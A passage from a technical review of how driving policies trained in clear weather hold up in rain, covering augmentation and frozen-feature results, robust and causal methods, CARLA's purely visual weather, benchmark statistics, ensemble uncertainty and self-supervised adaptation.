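| LTF | randomised styles | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | original | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | randomised styles | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | original | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | randomised styles | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
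| GTRS-Dense | frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

Training with randomised styles removed between a third and three-fifths of the loss, and training with frozen features removed about nine-tenths. Of the original planners, LTF left the road more often, while GTRS-Dense mainly made less progress and, in one restyled scene, planned almost no movement.

The table alone doesn't show that freezing matters, because DINOv3 is also a different and larger network than the ones it replaced. Wang and colleagues tested freezing separately by putting a smaller DINOv3 into LTF and either freezing it or fine-tuning it along with the planner. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images, but in the new styles the frozen version lost 2.2% and the fine-tuned one lost 7.5%. The original LTF lost 10.1%, so fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the improvement seen with the frozen version. An engineer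 who tested only on ordinary images would probably have chosen fine-tuning, which scored 86.8 on the larger standard test, against 86.4 for freezing.

LTF and DiffusionDrive learned by imitation, and GTRS-Dense learned to score a fixed set of candidate paths, so these planners were not reinforcement-learning policies. The test was open-loop, and its scores average five styles that Wang and colleagues do not list. The 1% loss therefore does not measure the effect of heavy rain, which may not be among the five.

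PIE-G, a reinforcement-learning method tested in *RL-ViGen*, also uses a frozen pretrained network, though an older and smaller one. In rain at sunset, it lost much less of its return than DrQ-v2 but slightly more than SVEA. Frozen features can evidently help a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the navdream result does not justify expecting a 1% loss in closed loop.

### Removing the influence of context

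Causal training methods try to remove associations that arise only from the context of a scene. Suppose that when the car ahead slows slightly, human drivers brake 90% of the time at junctions and 30% of the time elsewhere. If 80% of such slowing happens at junctions, drivers in the data brake in $0.8\times90+0.2\times30=78\%$ of cases. If junctions make up only 20% of the road, some of this association between slowing and braking comes from where the slowing happens.

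Back-door adjustment corrects for this by weighting each context $z$ by how common it is overall:

$$P(Y\mid do(S))=\sum_z P(Y\mid S,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $S$ is the slowing and $Y$ is the braking. The adjusted figure is $0.2\times90+0.8\times30=42\%$.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, build an approximation of this into a planner that learns by imitation. They run an existing planner over the nuScenes training set and group its internal codes for objects, maps and traffic into 19 typical contexts. While the new planner trains, a module estimates how much of each code the contexts can predict, and subtracts part of it:

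$$S_{\text{clean}}=S-G\odot C$$

$C$ is the predictable part, and $G$ is a learned gate that sets how much of it to remove from each component. The gate is necessary because context is often useful. For example, a driver who can see a junction should take it into account.

The method improved ordinary planning. It cut the average distance to the human driver's path from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%, compared with the small version of VAD, the planner it builds on. In the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive, it raised the success rate from 14.2% to 19.4%.

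The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. When Tang and colleagues set the car's measured speed to zero, both planners' errors grew about ninefold, to 4.80 metres for the new planner and 6.94 metres for VAD. The new planner had a clearer advantage when the measured speed was set to an unrealistic 100 metres a second, where its error grew 11-fold and VAD's grew 25-fold. None of the tests isolated the effect of rain.

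Back-door adjustment also sums only over contexts that occur in the data. In a clear-weather dataset, $P(\text{rain})$ is zero and there are no examples of how drivers respond in rain, so CausalVAD can't adjust for rain. It could still help in rain by weakening other shortcuts.

*CaRS* (2026) treats weather as the context to remove. Its model labels the road and other objects in images but does not drive. For each pair of images, a generator creates a series that changes gradually from one to the other, such as from cloudy to rainy, and the model averages its outputs over the series. The training loss includes the same kind of penalty as IRMv1, so that one classifier has to work at every stage of the change.

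The model did well on the kinds of change it had trained on. For roads in scenes changing from sunny to rainy, its Dice score was 94.7%, against 93.4% for the best competitor. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. When the model had trained only on changes from cloudy to rainy, its score on changes from sunny to rainy was 52%. A model trained on all the generated changes scored 58% on real driving images from the BDD100K dataset. These results show that a small lead in familiar weather is weak evidence of how well a model will do in unfamiliar weather. *CaRS* gives no competitors' scores for these harder tests, so the results don't show whether the causal part helped.

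### Preparing for less grip

None of the image methods teaches a policy that braking takes longer on a wet road. Randomising friction in the simulator can, but a policy trained on average reward may accept some crashes. Take the earlier example of a lorry stopped 30 metres ahead. The car can stop from 62 km/h on dry asphalt ($\mu=0.7$), 49 km/h on wet asphalt ($\mu=0.4$) and 26 km/h near aquaplaning ($\mu=0.1$). Suppose the reward is the speed in km/h, minus 100 for a collision, and the policy has no information about friction:

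| What training maximises | Reward at 62 km/h | Reward at 49 km/h | Reward at 26 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 90% dry and 10% wet | 52 | 49 | 26 |
| Average, 80% dry and 20% wet | 42 | 49 | 26 |
| Worst case of dry and wet | −38 | 49 | 26 |
| Worst case including near aquaplaning | −38 | −51 | 26 |

With wet roads in 10% of the drives, the best policy drives at 62 km/h and hits the lorry every time the road is wet. When the share rises to 20%, the best speed falls to 49 km/h. Whether the policy slows down depends on the share of drives with wet roads and the penalty for a crash, so adding wet roads to the simulator is not enough by itself.

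A robust Markov decision process replaces the average with a worst case over a set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ J_p(\pi)$$

At each step, training scores an action by the worst outcome the set allows. This guarantees that the policy's return will not fall below the worst-case value anywhere in the set, but the guarantee no longer applies if the real road is worse than anything in the set. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the car drives at 26 km/h even on a dry road. Giving the policy an estimate of friction, as described earlier, would avoid much of this slowness.

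*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent trains in a controlled setting where safety violations are allowed, then moves to the real world, where they may be disastrous. A simulated wet road is such a setting if its dynamics are close enough to those of a real one.

World models offer another way to practise with different dynamics. A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so a policy can learn from imagined drives. In December 2025, *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* proposed splitting this prediction in two:

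$$p(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'_{\text{env}}\mid s_{\text{env}},s_{\text{car}})\;p(s'_{\text{car}}\mid s_{\text{car}},a)$$

One factor predicts the surroundings and the other predicts the car's own motion from physical parameters, so engineers can change those parameters without retraining the model of the surroundings. The policy chooses a target state, such as a position and speed, and a separate controller works out the steering and braking.

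The paper adapts this design to a changed car in two ways. Policy adjustment converts each command into one that should produce the same motion with the new parameters. Policy augmentation trains the policy on imagined drives with both the old and new parameters, and gives it the ratio between the two sets as an input.

Only policy augmentation could deal with a large loss of grip. A clear-weather policy might brake at 5.9 m/s² (0.6 $g$), but no command can make the car brake that hard on a road with $\mu=0.4$, where the limit is 3.9 m/s². The policy has to brake earlier, which it can learn from imagined drives on slippery roads. The paper makes the same point about a car whose wheels can't turn as far as before.

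The experiments scaled the car's mass and maximum steering angle to between 50% and 150% of their training values, but did not vary friction. The paper reports that its new model was more robust than existing methods. In ordinary driving, the model did better than DreamerV3, a standard world-model method, at a roundabout but slightly worse at an intersection.

Applying the method to rain would require a different model of the car, because the paper's model is accurate only for sideways acceleration below $0.5\mu g$. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car reaches that limit at 47 km/h on dry asphalt and 36 km/h on wet. The split also leaves out changes in how other drivers behave.

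### Which method suits which shift

| Method | Observation shift | Less grip | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image shifts (DrQ) | little help | no | reinforcement learning, large losses in CARLA rain |
| Strong augmentation (SVEA, TLDA) | helps if it breaks the false cues | no | reinforcement learning, conflicting results in CARLA |
| Saliency and consistency (SCPL) | helps most in low light | no | reinforcement learning, 62% loss in rain at sunset against at least 90% for SAC |
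| Randomised appearance | helps within or near the range covered | no | other planners, a third to three-fifths of the loss removed |
| Frozen vision network | helps if its features are stable in rain | no | other planners, about nine-tenths of the loss removed |
| CausalVAD | may weaken some shortcuts | no | imitation, no separate rain test |
| CaRS | helps with familiar changes of weather | no | image labelling only |
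| Randomised friction | no | helps if the reward makes crashes costly enough | worked example above |
| Robust decision process | only if the set includes sensor errors | helps within the chosen set | theoretical guarantee |
| World model with vehicle dynamics | no | could help if friction is a parameter | reinforcement learning, tests of mass and steering |

The percentages come from different tasks and scores, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A car driving in monsoon rain would need one method to handle changes in appearance and another to handle changes in grip, and the two can conflict. For example, if SCPL's altered images included realistic rain, its policy loss would discourage the policy from slowing down on wet roads. A frozen vision network whose features hardly change in rain could cause a similar problem, and the planner would then need a rain sensor or a friction estimate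 to determine when to slow down.

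## What does a weather-shift benchmark measure, and what does it leave out?

A weather-shift benchmark measures how much a policy's score changes when the simulated weather changes. In CARLA, where researchers have tested most reinforcement-learning drivers, rain changes the camera image but not the grip of the tyres, so even the hardest rain simulates only some of a monsoon's effects on driving. The change in score also reflects chance, differences in light and routes, and the difficulty that rain adds for any driver.

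### Routes, weathers and scores

A typical benchmark has a fixed list of routes and two sets of weather conditions, one for training and one held out for testing. A frozen policy drives the routes in both sets, and researchers attribute the difference in its scores to the weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this design in the 2017 CARLA test, with six of the 18 combinations of weather and light that the simulator then offered.

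Two details of that design affect the scores. Routes to an arbitrary destination averaged 770 metres in the training town but only 360 metres in the new town, which gave the car less road on which to fail. Comparing new weather with a new town therefore makes the new town look easier than it was. During reinforcement learning, a collision ended the attempt, but in the test the car had to drive on, which the policy had never practised.

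Mallak and Maalouf note in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) that the 2019 benchmark NoCrash varies traffic density as well as weather. It counts a drive with a serious collision as a failure, so its success rates are not comparable with those from 2017. *RL-ViGen* comes closer to testing how policies trained in clear weather perform in rain because its policies train in one fixed setting, but its difficulty levels combine rain with lighting changes, and its main score is the return.

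Each common score can misjudge some drives:

| Score | What it measures | A drive it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | share of drives that reach the goal in time | in the 2017 test, a car that hits another and still arrives counts as a success |
| Route completion | share of the route or time covered | a car that crashes nine-tenths of the way scores 90% |
| Infractions per kilometre | collisions, lane departures and similar errors | a car that stops for no reason after 100 metres has a perfect record |
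| Return | sum of the rewards | a fast, dangerous drive can beat a slow, safe one if the penalties are small |

A benchmark should report at least one score for progress and one for safety, because a policy can improve either score by worsening the other. This matters more in rain because slowing down is often correct.

### What CARLA's rain changes

According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the weather settings affect only the colour camera's images. They do not change how vehicles move or what other sensors record. CARLA's tutorial *1st. World and client* also describes weather changes as purely visual.

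Both pages document older releases, but the current development code, which runs on a newer graphics engine, also appears not to link rain to grip. The list of weather settings in the CARLA source has 14 entries, including rain, puddles, wetness, fog and wind, but none for friction. The functions listed in CARLA's *Weather.cpp File Reference* control the sun, moon, clouds, fog and lighting. Another file could still link rain to grip, though nothing in these two suggests it.

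Sun and colleagues' "slippery" roads therefore probably only looked slippery, unless their code lowered the friction separately. That would explain why plain SAC drove almost as far on a wet road at noon as on a dry one. A drop in performance in CARLA rain normally comes from the altered images, so a method that does well there has not shown that it can brake on a wet road.

CARLA's weather settings do not change the lidar data, although water degraded the lidar in the German rain hall. A policy that drives by lidar alone would therefore receive the same input in simulated rain as in clear weather. A policy with both a camera and a lidar can appear robust because only its camera data changes.

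The camera images are also less realistic than the names of the presets suggest. Each weather setting works independently, so raising the rainfall to its maximum does not wet the road or create puddles. The presets combine these settings, but a researcher who varies them one by one has to combine them by hand. Puddles always form in the same places on a given map, so a policy trained and tested on the same wet map could learn where they are. The rainfall setting runs from 0 to 100 with no unit, so nobody can say whether "hard rain" means 20 mm/h or 70 mm/h.

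The rain can also look different from one version of CARLA to another. CARLA's *Releases* lists new image effects for rainy weather in version 0.9.14, and a new graphics engine, lighting system and physics engine in version 0.10.0. Two papers that both report "hard rain at sunset" may therefore have tested their policies on quite different images. According to a note in the development code, the fog setting's default maximum is "too thin for a heavy-rain veil", which was one of the main effects that Yang, Zhang and Wang filmed in Singapore. In the same code, changing only the rainfall setting can also change the lighting. Under complete cloud cover, maximum rainfall cuts the clouds' own glow to a quarter and triples the strength of the light from the sky.

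The *Weather* page in the monoDrive simulator's documentation describes conditions that change both visual and physical effects, but a vendor's description doesn't measure how realistic those effects are.

### How to make the simulated road slippery

A researcher can lower the grip in CARLA in two ways. CARLA's *Control and monitor vehicle physics* shows how to set the friction of each wheel while the simulation runs, one vehicle at a time. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* describes an invisible box that sets the friction of vehicles inside it. The box can cover a slippery patch under a puddle or a whole wet district, depending on its size. It is still in the current code, in *FrictionTrigger.h*.

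The friction setting differs from the coefficient $\mu$ used earlier for braking distances. It defaults to 2.0 in the reference, while $\mu$ for real dry asphalt is closer to 0.7. A researcher therefore has to calibrate it, for example by braking as hard as possible from 50 km/h and adjusting the setting until the car stops in about 14 metres for dry asphalt or 25 metres for wet. If the car stops in 5 metres, the simulated road has far more grip than any real one, and a policy trained on it will learn to brake much too late.

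The other vehicles also need reduced tyre grip. If only the test car has it, the car ahead can still stop from 50 km/h in 14 metres while the test car needs 25. The test would then produce rear-end collisions caused more by the difference in grip than by the policy.

### Is simulated weather an observation shift?

Rain that lasts for a whole drive counts as an observation shift if the state $s$ leaves out the weather's appearance. Wibowo and colleagues include the weather in the state, so they class the same rain as a change in the initial state. Both classifications can be correct because they depend on how the state is defined.

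Let $x$ be the positions of the road, vehicles and people, and let $w$ be the weather. The camera produces an image with probability $p(o\mid x,w)$, and this function is the same in training and test. If the state is the pair $(x,w)$, only the starting conditions have changed, since $w$ was always clear before and is now always rain. If the state is $x$ alone, the image depends on the mix of weathers in each condition $e$:

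$$p_e(o\mid x)=\sum_w p(o\mid x,w)\,p_e(w)$$

Changing the weather distribution $p_e(w)$ from all clear to all rain also changes $p_e(o\mid x)$, the distribution of observations given the state. The same change can therefore be described as a weather shift or an observation shift. Because the policy receives identical images under both descriptions, no experiment can show that one of them is wrong.

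The choice still affects how useful the label is. Wibowo and colleagues' version separates changes in the world from changes in the sensor. They class altered camera settings and corrupted readings as changes to the observation mechanism, so rain in the air and water on the lens would get different labels. The separate labels help because a better wiper can remove only the water on the lens.

For other purposes their labels are too broad or misleading. They class both new weather and new road layouts in *RL-ViGen* as changes in the initial state, although retraining a policy's perception might solve the weather problem but do little to help it drive an unfamiliar roundabout. They class lighting that changes during a drive as a change in the dynamics, even if the car brakes exactly as before, so an engineer who read only "dynamics shift" might start by checking the tyres.

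Friction raises the same difficulty. One could add the friction coefficient $\mu$ to the state, and a road that stays slippery for the whole drive would then be just another starting condition. Wibowo and colleagues do not seem to go this far, since they class the altered motion as a change in the dynamics when a benchmark replaces one robot arm with another that moves differently. For a rain test, "observation shift" and "dynamics shift" are the more practical labels because they distinguish perception errors from braking errors. Whichever labels it uses, a benchmark should list the settings it changed, because readers cannot tell what the labels mean without them.

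### One change at a time in VISTA

Mallak and Maalouf tested driving policies in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives and redraws them from the car's new position as the policy steers. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They then changed one, two or three factors at a time and measured how often the policy finished a closed-loop drive. The policies were trained by imitation, so the results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

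Averaged over the policies they tested, these changes lowered the success rate by:

| Change | Drop |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |

The losses from separate changes do not simply add together. If the losses from night and from urban streets were independent, a policy would keep $0.690\times0.688\approx47\%$ of its score after both changes, a loss of 53%. The measured loss was 29%, smaller than the loss of about 31% from either change alone. Other combinations caused much larger losses. For example, moving from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced the score by 81%.

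The 2017 CARLA test also shows that testing new weather and a new town separately may not predict how a driver performs when both change. On straight routes, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' modular driver reached the goal in 100% of attempts in new weather and 92% in a new town, but only 50% when both changed. When it had to reach any destination on empty streets, it succeeded in 24% of attempts in the new town and 47% when the weather was also new. Predictions from the separate tests would have been too high for the straight routes and too low for the other task.

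Mallak and Maalouf report a small loss from rain in VISTA, but they give no rainfall rate and call the rain moderate in one place and light in another. The figure also seems to come from very few policies. In their table comparing policies trained in one, two and three environments, only one result has rain as the only change. That policy used frozen features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained vision model, and was trained in three environments, including a dry urban one. It scored 93.1% in urban rain, and its loss of 6.9 points from a perfect score matches the reported average loss for rain.

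The 31% average for night seems to include much weaker policies, so comparing it with the 7% average for rain does not show that night is four times worse. A policy with the same BLIP-2 features, trained only on dry rural roads by day, lost just 8 points at night. For a strong policy, rain may therefore be nearly as harmful as darkness.

More results from that single-environment policy suggest another problem:

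| Environment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day (training) | 100% |
| Rural, dry, night | 92.1% |
| Urban, dry, day | 60.6% |
| Urban, dry, night | 84.8% |
| Urban, rain, day | 80.7% |

On urban streets, rain appears to have improved the policy's driving by 20 points. Each environment had 100 drives, so the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting could make edges clearer at night, but that would not explain the gain in daytime rain. VISTA needs a recording made in the rain, and the gain probably arose because that recording came from an easier stretch of road. If so, the test measures the combined effect of changing the weather and the route. CARLA is less realistic but can avoid this problem because it can simulate any weather on any road.

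The drives were also short, lasting at most 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or 6.7 seconds. The car in the earlier example, which loses most of its steering correction in the rain, took 12 seconds to drift half a metre, so a test this short would have counted its drive as a success.

A weather-shift benchmark also leaves out computing time if its simulator pauses the traffic while the policy processes each image. BLIP-2 policies had the best average success rate in unfamiliar conditions, at 88.5%, but took about 2.4 seconds per image. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres in that time.

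### The missing control

If a policy trained in clear weather succeeds in 90% of drives in clear weather and 45% in rain, its relative degradation is 50%. This figure does not measure how much of the loss better training could recover. To estimate that, researchers need to compare the policy with a control trained in rain that has the same design and amount of training.

Suppose the rain-trained policy succeeds in 70% of the same rainy drives. The loss then splits into two parts:

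$$\underbrace{90-45}_{45\text{ points lost}}=\underbrace{(90-70)}_{20\text{: harder driving}}+\underbrace{(70-45)}_{25\text{: the shift}}$$

Even a policy well trained for rain lost 20 points compared with clear-weather driving. The other 25 points of the clear-weather policy's loss reflect its lack of training for rain.

This split depends on how well the control, the rain-trained policy, was trained. If longer training raised its score to 80%, the harder driving would account for only 10 points and the shift for 35. The 25 points are therefore best read as the minimum that better training could recover, and it might also recover some of the other 20. The benchmark should also test the rain-trained policy in clear weather. If the policy scores only 70% there too, its score in rain reflects its training more than the difficulty of rain.

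The control is needed because rain may not always make driving harder by a similar amount. For the modular driver in the 2017 test, the new weathers were easier than the familiar ones, so a policy that scored the same in both might still have lost performance because of the shift.

### How many drives are enough?

A success rate from a limited number of drives is only an estimate. With $n$ independent drives and a true success rate $p$, the measured rate will fall within about

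$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true rate 95% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Drives | Uncertainty either way |
|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |

With 50 drives, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The difference between two scores is more uncertain, because both contain error. If each score in the control example came from 50 drives, the 25 points attributed to the shift would be uncertain by 19 points either way, and the 20 points attributed to harder driving would be uncertain by 15. Such a test could show that the shift causes some of the loss, but not whether it causes more than harder driving does.

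Testing both policies on the same routes makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult junction then affects both scores. Suppose each policy drives the same 100 rainy routes. Both succeed on 44, only the rain-trained policy succeeds on 26, only the clear-weather policy succeeds on 1, and both fail on 29. The success rates are still 70% and 45%, but the uncertainty of the 25-point difference is now about 9 points, compared with 13 if the policies had driven unrelated sets of routes. Mallak and Maalouf compare policies on matched routes and random seeds. They also apply a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, because some differences would otherwise look significant by chance.

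Testing one trained policy on more drives cannot replace training and testing several, because the same reinforcement learning program can produce a good or a poor policy depending on its random seed. Suppose the true success rates of different training runs vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing one policy on 500 drives estimates the method's average success rate with a standard error of about 10 points, almost all of it because only one run was sampled. Testing five policies on 100 drives each takes the same amount of test driving and reduces the standard error to about 5 points.

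### Which policy is best?

The answer can depend entirely on how a benchmark summarises the scores. Here are three invented policies with their success rates:

| Policy | Clear | Moderate rain | Violent rain | Average in rain | Average relative degradation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 55% | 39% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 45% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

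Policy A has the best average, B has the best worst case, and C has the smallest relative degradation even though it fails four times out of five. Relative degradation is useful for studying why a policy loses performance, but it should not be the basis for choosing one. DrQ's small relative loss in the harshest *RL-ViGen* weather is a real example of this problem.

Relative degradation has another weakness when the score is a return: the percentage depends on where the reward's designers set zero. Suppose a return falls from 90 to 45, a loss of 50%. If the researchers add a bonus of 100 to every drive, the returns become 190 and 145, and the loss shrinks to 24% without any change in the driving. A success rate avoids this problem because its zero has a fixed meaning.

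The average depends on how often each kind of rain occurs. If 95% of rainy driving is in moderate rain and 5% in violent rain, A's average rises to 77.5% and B's to 54.5%. A is probably the better choice for a car that can park during a cloudburst. But A's 30% success rate in violent rain is unacceptable for a car that has to finish its route, whatever the average.

The worst case is the right measure for that second car, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 50% in each of ten weathers, and a researcher tests it on 50 drives in each. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 39%, and testing more weathers would push that average lower. The researcher can guard against this by finding the worst weather in one set of drives and then measuring it again in a fresh set.

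### A test for the monsoon

A clear-to-monsoon test has to vary four things: what the sensors record, how well the tyres grip, where water covers the road, and how other people drive. CARLA already has commands for much of this, but they need to work together:

| Factor | What the tester changes | What needs particular care |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | rain, fog, wetness, glare, and water on the lens | keep the sun fixed; add matching errors to lidar and radar |
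| Grip | tyre friction, calibrated by braking distance | apply the same friction to every vehicle |
| Flooding | standing water that hides markings, slows the car or blocks the road | count a safe stop or detour as a success where the road is impassable |
| Traffic | slower speeds, bunching, and swerving around water | keep the number of vehicles the same unless density is part of the test |

Flooding is the hardest of these to simulate. CARLA's puddle setting can make a road look completely covered, but the water has no depth. The tester would have to add the physical effects, for example by placing a friction trigger over the water and using CARLA's command for applying force to a vehicle, which could imitate the drag on its wheels. To simulate traffic, the tester can use commands, available since CARLA 0.9.14, that set other vehicles' speeds and shift them sideways within their lanes.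 These values should come from recordings of real traffic, because drivers in a flooded city may not behave as a programmer expects.

Testing each factor separately is necessary to find the cause of a failure, but it can miss the failure altogether. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and would first detect an obstacle 26 metres ahead in clear weather. Rain delays detection by half a second, which costs 7 metres:

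| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, dry road | 14 m | stops |
| Rainy view, dry road | 21 m | stops |
| Clear view, wet road | 25 m | stops |
| Rainy view, wet road | 32 m | hits the obstacle |

The policy crashes every time visibility and tire grip are both reduced, but not when only one is, so testing each alone would show no loss in performance.

Four factors, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, so running 50 drives in each takes 800 drives per policy. Every drive contributes to the estimate for every factor. To estimate the average effect of grip, the tester compares the 400 slippery drives with the other 400, with an uncertainty of about plus or minus 7 points. If the tester instead split the 800 drives among five conditions (clear weather and each factor alone), each comparison would be between two sets of only 160 drives, the uncertainty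 would rise to 11 points, and no drive would combine factors.

A benchmark should report the result for each of the 16 combinations, not only averages across them. In the braking example, low grip lowers the success rate by 50 points on average, but it does no harm when the view is clear and causes a crash in every drive when the view is rainy. The two most important combinations, with none of the factors and with all four, need 400 drives each for their success rates to be accurate to within about 5 points.

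At least the clear-weather policy and a control trained in the simulated monsoon should drive every combination. The drives should be divided among several training runs of each policy. A third driver that receives the exact positions of all vehicles and the true friction would help show which routes can be completed. If even this driver cannot complete a flooded route, a camera-based policy's failure there is not evidence against that policy.

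Researchers should separate the effects of rain and darkness by including a dry dusk and a rainy noon in the tests. Not all of the highway studies in CARLA did this. Researchers should choose every setting of the clear-weather policy using only clear-weather drives, because the comparison of invariance methods showed that even a few decisions made on test data can change which method appears best. They should also publish the simulator version, the braking distances and some sample images, because readers cannot tell from a preset's name how much the policy could see or how quickly its car could stop.

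## What can a car do when the rain is unlike anything in its training?

Even a thoroughly tested car will sometimes meet rain that its tests didn't cover. It can then detect that conditions have changed, adapt its driving, or stop. Researchers have studied detection mainly on unfamiliar roads, and adaptation in simulated rain or on robots. On real flooded streets, the robotaxi company Waymo has mostly relied on stopping, and has sometimes done so too late.

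### Disagreement as a warning

A single network produces a plan for any image, even one taken through a sheet of water. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task with different random starting weights and often on different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer in familiar scenes but does not constrain them in unfamiliar ones, so strong disagreement between them suggests that the input is new.

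Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner on this idea and called it robust imitative planning. Each network $k$ learns from recorded drives how likely an expert would be to take path $y$ given the sensor data $x$. The disagreement about a path is the variance of these ratings:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

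The planner then chooses the path whose worst rating is best:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big]$$

The last term favours paths that end near the goal $G$. A second version replaces the minimum with an average. Filos and colleagues illustrate the choice with three networks and three paths, the first two of which would end in disaster:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
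|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst rating | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Disagreement $u$ | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Network 1 alone would choose path 1, and network 2 alone would choose path 2. Only path 3 has no rating below 0.3, so the planner takes it.

To test the planner, Filos and colleagues trained it in one CARLA town by imitating the simulator's autopilot, with lidar as the sensor. Their benchmark, CARNOVEL, then sent it onto kinds of road that the town did not have. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without any infraction:

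| Driver | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Deep imitative model (one network) | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best single rating | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using several networks was not enough by itself. The version that followed the most optimistic network succeeded at only 6% of roundabouts, while the cautious version succeeded at 42%, twice the single network's rate.

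Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before each one. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. At 50 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in four seconds. That is enough distance to stop on an ordinary wet road, where stopping takes about 25 metres, but not when the car is close to aquaplaning and needs 98.

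The driving models learned by imitation, and these tests changed the shape of the road rather than the weather. Running the same planner in CARLA's rain would reveal little, because the simulator's weather does not alter lidar data and so would not increase disagreement among the ensemble's models.

A detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and false alarms are a problem when danger is rare. Suppose it flags 95% of dangerous moments and 5% of safe ones. If one moment in a thousand is dangerous in clear weather, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. If one in ten is dangerous in a cloudburst, about 68% are. Nearly all the stops made by a car that stopped at every alarm would therefore be needless in clear weather, compared with about a third in the cloudburst.

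### Confident and wrong

A network's confidence does not measure how familiar an image is. Suppose a policy steers left with probability $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, where $x$ is the difference in brightness between the two sides of the road. In the clear training images, $x$ lies between −2 and 2, so the probability is at most about 98%. If glare on a wet road pushes $x$ to 5, the probability rises to 99.995%, although the policy has never trained on such an image, and it gets still closer to 100% as $x$ moves farther above the training range.

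An ensemble helps only if its members have learned different things. In the earlier two-feature example, a policy steered by the lane line with weight $k_1$ and by brightness with weight $k_2$. Different starting weights lead to different policies, all of them perfect in clear weather. The last two columns show the steering as a multiple of the correct amount:

| Starting weights $(k_1,k_2)$ | Learned weights | Clear weather | Brightness cue reversed by rain |
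|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | −1.4 |

The three policies disagree in rain, so the car can detect the problem. But they all steer the wrong way, so neither averaging them nor choosing one is safe. If all three had started from zero, they would have made the same mistake without disagreeing.

Low grip is even harder to detect, because a camera may record nothing unusual until the car brakes, so every network in an ensemble can produce the same plan, suited to a dry road. The car could instead compare its actual deceleration with the expected value. Suppose a policy trained on dry roads brakes from 50 km/h at 0.6 $g$, starting 16 metres from a stopped lorry, but the road allows only 0.4 $g$. After half a second the car is travelling at 43 km/h instead of the expected 39. That difference is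 easy to measure, but by then the car needs 18 metres to stop and has only 10 left.

### Learning without a reward

A car driving in the rain usually has no reward signal to learn from. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, used a task that supplies its own correct answers. Their policy has an encoder and an action head, which chooses actions from the encoder's features. A second head looks at the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action came between them:

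$$L=\ell\big(a_t,\ \pi_s(\pi_e(o_t),\pi_e(o_{t+1}))\big)$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the encoder, $\pi_s$ is the second head, and $\ell$ measures the error of the guess. The robot records its own actions, so nobody has to label anything. During training, the network minimises this error together with the usual reinforcement-learning loss. After deployment, it takes one small learning step on $L$ at each moment, which changes the encoder but not the action head.

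Raindrops on a car's camera lens might make the second head misjudge the steering. Correcting that error would push the encoder towards features that again show how the car is moving. But $L$ does not measure whether the car stays on the road, so the correction helps only if the action head needs the same features.

The method improved results in 31 of 36 test environments, which included simulated robots, a maze game and a real robot arm, but no driving. Some gains were modest. With new colours, adaptation raised a simulated walker's return from 406 to 468, or 15%, while training on randomised colours instead reached 594. With episodes ten times as long, the gain from adaptation was 44%. A car might therefore gain little from adapting to a short cloudburst.

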